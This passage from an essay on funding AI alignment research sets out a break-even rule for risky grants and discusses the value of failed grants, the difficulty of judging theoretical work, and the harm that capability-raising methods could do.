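p × V > C.

To break even, a $1 million grant has to be worth about $3.6 million when it succeeds if the hit rate is 28%, and $10 million if the hit rate is 10%. A funder can therefore accept many failures if the grants are small or a success would be extremely valuable. But an applicant can make almost any strange idea look worthwhile by assuming a large enough value for success, so they should have to defend that value as carefully as the probability.

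A failed grant can also be useful if it shows other people where not to look. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that new areas have set-up costs, so the first money may achieve little directly, but the value of learning how promising an area is can outweigh those costs. In alignment, that value depends on researchers publishing what went wrong.

Someone also has to be able to tell success from failure. This is fairly easy for a training method with good tests and much harder for a new theory of how superintelligent AI would behave. Other researchers may take years to build on a good theory, so a funder should plan for fewer and longer grants in such areas. A one-year pilot would mostly show who can produce results quickly.

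The case for accepting a low hit rate is weakest when failures can do harm as well as waste money. With one screen, the funder supports 18 bad areas for every 7 good ones. If the average bad area did 39% as much harm as the average good area did good, the programme would have no net benefit, even before counting the cost of the grants. Most failed theories will do no harm because nobody will use them. A training method that makes models more capable but not safer is more dangerous because companies would have strong reasons to adopt it.
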